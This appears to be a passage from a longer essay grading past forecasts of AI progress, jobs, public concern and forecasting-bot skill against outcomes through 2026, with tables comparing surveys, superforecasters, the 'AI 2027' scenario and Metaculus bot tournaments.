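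In Step 1, it is safer to count only forecasts whose deadlines have passed. A forecast that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2026 but can't fail until 2030, so counting successes before their deadlines pass makes people who predict fast change look more accurate than they are.

### Trying the baseline on a survey

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people in a survey to forecast various measures of AI for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the answers of 421 people. They were not a representative sample. Half expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030, and most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X.

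A simple skill score compares their median forecast with an assumption of no change:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of assuming no change)

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than "no change" scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For the benchmarks, the starting value includes OpenAI's o3 model where it had a score, although some people answered before o3 came out.

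| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
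| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well, but their error on public concern was nearly eight times what it would have been if they had assumed no change.

But "no change" is too easy to beat for anything that is growing quickly, so a reader should also compare forecasts with a trend. Revenue is an example. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, and Epoch AI later estimated that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which is closer than the median forecast but still far too low, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold over the following year.

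People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted one year of benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected them later. The scores therefore did little to settle their disagreement about the next ten years.

### Superforecasters at 98%

The Forecasting Research Institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, covers 38 of the 172 questions that the tournament's 169 participants answered in 2022. Progress on four AI measures surprised nearly everyone. The table shows the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

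| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters, who have excellent records, were almost 98% sure that AI wouldn't win gold so soon, and they were wrong. Under the logarithmic rule, their penalty on this question would be 3.8, compared with 2.5 for the experts.

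Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin, but individuals in both groups did worse than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

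The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who always expects things to go on as before will have a good record on such questions, but that record would be almost no help in judging whether she could foresee a disorderly transition.

The same people were much too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured about 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. So the forecasters underestimated progress in software but overestimated progress in heavy equipment that has to be financed and built. An AI transition will involve plenty of both.

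### Why Todd's panel fell behind

Todd was more bullish than most forecasters, but he still underestimated AI progress. He joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and made forecasts that he describes as rushed. The table compares some of his forecasts, and some from other groups, with the outcomes he reports.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
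| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

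The forecasts about mathematics were the least accurate. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, according to Live Science, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters still gave it a 5% chance of happening that year.

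Todd offers two explanations. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the speed-up was temporary. He also misread benchmark scores. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can signal a large later one. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

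The exact size of these misses depends on the resolution rules. LiveCodeBench Pro changes its problems every quarter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one quarter's set, well below Todd's 53%. Either figure is higher than his forecast for a year later, but a question with a 40% threshold would have resolved differently depending on which set of problems counted.

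Forecasts can also be too slow without being overconfident. Todd reports that three of his formal forecasts landed inside the ranges he had given, so he estimated his uncertainty better than he chose his central guesses. Other people's ranges look worse. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes asking readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions such as how AI would rank in a programming contest. On that question, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right.

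In his review, Todd found the leaders of AI companies only slightly too optimistic. He thinks that a reader who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. A list like AI Forecast Ledger's rightly counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, but a year's delay hardly matters for a forecast about the whole of the 2030s.

Expert forecasts of AI progress have not always been too slow. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey of 352 AI scientists, taken about six years before ChatGPT, and judged their expectations for 32 milestones "just right" overall. A forecaster who corrects for past slowness assumes that the experts of 2026 are more like those of 2022 than those of 2016.

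### How "AI 2027" has done

The best-known aggressive forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario with dated events leading to superhuman AI in 2027. In February 2026, two of its writers graded its first year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, at which a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. A preliminary update in July raised the estimated pace to about 75%, or 16 months for each predicted year.

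The individual predictions behind the aggregate varied a lot in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase.

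The method of averaging matters too. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories of prediction and then across them. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they think this is a worse guide. METR's time horizon was moving at 104% of the pace implied by Lifland and Kokotajlo's model, but at 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, because the graph contained an error.

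They also judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace, which is harder for an outsider to check. For instance, the scenario predicted that coding agents would take instructions through Slack or Teams. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't think this use was especially large, but they counted the prediction as right in spirit, which a stricter grader might not have done.

When the writers published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were later. A pace below 100% therefore doesn't show that their forecasts were too fast. Advanced AI might take decades longer than expected but can't arrive before today, and this long tail of late dates makes the median later than the most likely year. Anyone grading a forecaster on a scenario should ask whether it was meant to represent the most likely date or the median.

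The forecasters' median dates have moved a good deal. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. By November, Lifland and colleagues had taken METR's report on Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by then below 4%.

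If METR's estimate is right, some of the most bullish AI forecasters underestimated progress, and their model gave more than 96% probability to something false. METR's range was wide, though, so this error is less certain than the one about the Mathematical Olympiad.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three members of the team finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey, and they did particularly well at predicting that public concern would stay low. These results cover only staff who agreed to have their names published with their forecasts, which is another reason to begin by asking for the complete list.

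### A forecast that fell due in August

*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, published by Ren and Khoja in December 2025, gives dozens of probabilities, most with a deadline and many with detailed resolution terms. It gave an 85% chance that a frontier AI system would score over 90% on SWE-Bench Verified by the end of August 2026. The best score when the paper came out was about 81%. Anthropic reported a score above 90% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the forecast came true months before the deadline and received a Brier penalty of about 0.02.

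They also gave a 90% chance that, by the end of March 2027, AI agents would be able to do eight-hour software tasks at least half the time. That has already happened, but under the rule about deadlines it shouldn't count yet. Their other forecast that has come due, on AI's skill at geopolitical forecasting, is much harder to settle.

Their list is useful to future graders because it extends well beyond benchmarks. It includes a 70% chance that by the end of 2029 there will be a $1 billion company founded and run by one person, and a 75% chance that world output will double within some four-year period ending by 2040. But very few of these broader forecasts have reached their deadlines, so their track record so far is on capabilities.

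### The white-collar job losses

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, compares this warning with a July 2026 essay by Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics.

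McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there were roughly as many job openings as unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was close to its highest level in decades. He also compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs. Unemployment had not risen in the first group relative to the second.

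That comparison is better evidence than the overall unemployment rate, because a recession could raise the overall rate even if AI had no effect, and growth elsewhere could hide job losses caused by AI. But the comparison misses graduates looking for their first job, the group Amodei's forecast was most specific about. A firm can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off, and a graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation to classify as exposed.

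McCrory attributes the lack of an effect to AI's uneven abilities. Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's database, and complicated work still needs somebody to direct the system and catch its mistakes. He doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by the summer of 2027. McCrory doesn't seem to be following a company line, since Anthropic's chief executive hasn't been giving a reassuring answer about jobs, even though the company might benefit from one.

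Amodei's window runs until May 2030, so the headline's claim that he "was wrong" is premature. His shortest timeline, one year, has passed without the job losses. For the forecast to come true in the time left, unemployment would have to rise by almost six percentage points in under four years, or in under three if McCrory is right about the next year. Amodei also said "could" and gave no probability, so the forecast will be hard to score even in 2030.

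His position has also shifted. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people may expand the remaining 10% to fill their time and become far more productive. In June he said that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. Critics and admirers could later each quote whichever statement supported their view of his record.

Amodei's warning wasn't typical of forecasters. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and so far they have been right. Among predictions whose outcomes are known, those that overstated AI's effect on work come mainly from famous individuals, such as Hinton on radiologists and Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025.

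### Almost no record on laws

These records contain very few resolved forecasts about AI laws. The 2025 survey had no question about legislation, and the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI progress. The closest to a political result is the survey's question about public concern, which respondents overestimated by a factor of three.

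Other political forecasts are still open. Ren and Khoja give a 45% chance that AI or automation will be among the five most important issues for voters before the 2028 US election, and an 85% chance that AI will be at least as big a political issue as abortion by the end of 2028. Neither result would show whether a legislature can pass an effective law in time.

This is the most serious gap for anyone forecasting a disorderly transition, because that forecast differs from an ordinary forecast of fast AI progress in predicting slow institutions. The short-term questions suggested earlier, about regulators and courts, would start to fill it, but someone would have to answer and score a few hundred of them.

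### Too slow on machines, too fast on people?

These records suggest the hypothesis that forecasters underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how quickly it will affect society. The evidence fits the claim about capabilities better than the claim about social effects.

| Subject | Forecasts that were too slow | About right | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 2022 tournament benchmarks; most LEAP forecasts in Todd; advanced mathematics | Scientists surveyed before ChatGPT; RE-Bench and FrontierMath for 2025 | "AI 2027" on most 2025 measures; SWE-Bench Verified for 2025 |
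| Adoption and revenue | Share of work done with AI help; revenue of AI companies | | Altman on agents in 2025 |
| Jobs and growth | | Most forecasters in Todd, so far | Hinton on radiologists |
| Public opinion | | | Concern about technology in 2025 |
| Laws | Too few to say | Too few to say | Too few to say |

Revenue, which measures how much people will pay to use AI, is the clearest counterexample to the second half of the hypothesis. Forecasters underestimated it twice. Even the respondents to the 2025 survey, who were unusually optimistic about AI progress, guessed about half of the true figure. The hypothesis fits the record better if "social effects" means jobs and politics, but then the only evidence for it is one survey question and a few famous quotations.

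Suppose it is true anyway. Each error would change a forecast of disorder in a different way, and the changes need not add up to much. Take a forecaster who multiplies the four steps described earlier:

| Correction | AI arrives in time | People use it widely | Institutions respond too late | Damage passes the threshold | Disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 31% |
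| AI improves faster than she thought | 90% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| People also adopt it more slowly | 90% | 60% | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| The public also worries less than she thought | 90% | 60% | 90% | 70% | 34% |

The inputs are invented, but the direction of each effect is realistic. Faster capabilities raise the risk of disorder, and slower adoption lowers it. Forecasters who overestimate public concern will be too optimistic about order, because politicians under less pressure than expected are likely to act later. So even if people exaggerate AI's social effects, that isn't necessarily a reason to expect a calm transition.

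The correction also depends on how she defines disorder. If one AI-driven attack counts, the error about capabilities matters most, and she should probably raise her estimate. If the definition requires mass unemployment by 2030, the lack of any visible effect by mid-2026 should lower her estimate.

### Are AI models now as good as superforecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. ForecastBench draws some of its questions from data series, such as share prices, and others from prediction platforms. On the combined leaderboard, the institute couldn't statistically distinguish systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind from superforecasters. On the platform questions alone, Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

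This happened faster than superforecasters had expected. In results published that February, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark in 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Matching the benchmark is easier than beating it, but their forecast implied that a visible gap would last longer.

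Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an obvious interest in the answer, but its objections are worth taking seriously. The company's *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated, although much of their accuracy comes from discussion and updating. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems answering newer questions, and it accepts that the adjustment gets less reliable with time.

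Good Judgment also suspects AI forecasters of copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on some questions, and the answers of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether any forecaster did better than the price. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and none clearly beat it after a correction for testing so many. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. The best AI system and the best humans may therefore perform about equally well partly because neither can improve much on the market price.

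Live tournaments on new questions are a cleaner test. Metaculus pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bots' average score relative to the professionals, where zero means equal:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
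| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in the latest season is far too small to distinguish from luck (*p* = 0.935). This is better evidence of parity than most earlier claims offered, since those relied on asking models about events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 Metaculus analyses up to May, explains that with this method search results can leak the answer, and a model can't reliably ignore what it learned in training.

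Other evidence points the same way. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he had changed his mind by *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition, though he now works with a company that makes one. The trading profits reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) are harder to weigh. One founder told Alexander at a conference that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market, but founders whose AIs lost money were presumably less likely to talk about it.

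In their second forecast, which fell due on November 30, Ren and Khoja gave a 60% chance that AI would "meaningfully outperform most trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events. In Wilson's individual rankings, four professionals beat every bot, and the best bot beat the other six. Six is a majority of a highly trained group, but the bot was the best of 274 and probably had some luck, and the questions weren't all geopolitical. Ren and Khoja also said that beating superforecasters would be enough for a "yes", and a tie doesn't meet that test. The wording allows a verdict either way, but "yes" seems slightly more defensible because "most trained humans" is a lower standard than superforecasters.

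### Why that skill may not carry over to disorder

AI systems are therefore about as good as top human forecasters at questions with clear answers and short deadlines. Questions about a disorderly transition differ from these in several ways.

The deadlines are the most obvious difference. The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from July 2024, so no comparison with them can yet cover more than about two and a half years. Good Judgment says the questions resolved so far lean towards short-term topics with plenty of data, while many of the longer-term questions that depend on judgment are still pending.

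AI forecasters also have no market price to copy or data series to extend when they forecast a disorderly transition. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions and found that it did about as well as the market. The system's explanations referred heavily to market-based trackers. To forecast disorder, it would have to judge how a legislature behaves under unfamiliar pressure without such a guide, and nobody has yet shown how well it can do that.

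Alexander calls AI an anomaly for forecasting. Methods that work elsewhere have kept underestimating its progress, and the AI forecasters that gave a 5% chance to a Millennium Prize solution made the same mistake as the humans. Some of the experts he spoke to don't think this shows a real weakness. But if models and people make the same errors about AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and an AI's estimate of the chance of a disorderly transition is not an independent second opinion.

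The people who build successful bots are wary of very high probabilities. The Metaculus review reports that 47% of the top 15 prize-winners in an autumn 2025 tournament set a maximum and minimum on their bots' forecasts, compared with 29% of the lower half of winners. They probably do this because one forecast near 100% based on a misread question or outdated news story can wipe out a season's gains. A bot with a ceiling of 97% will report at most 97% for a disorderly transition, even if its analysis produces a higher probability.
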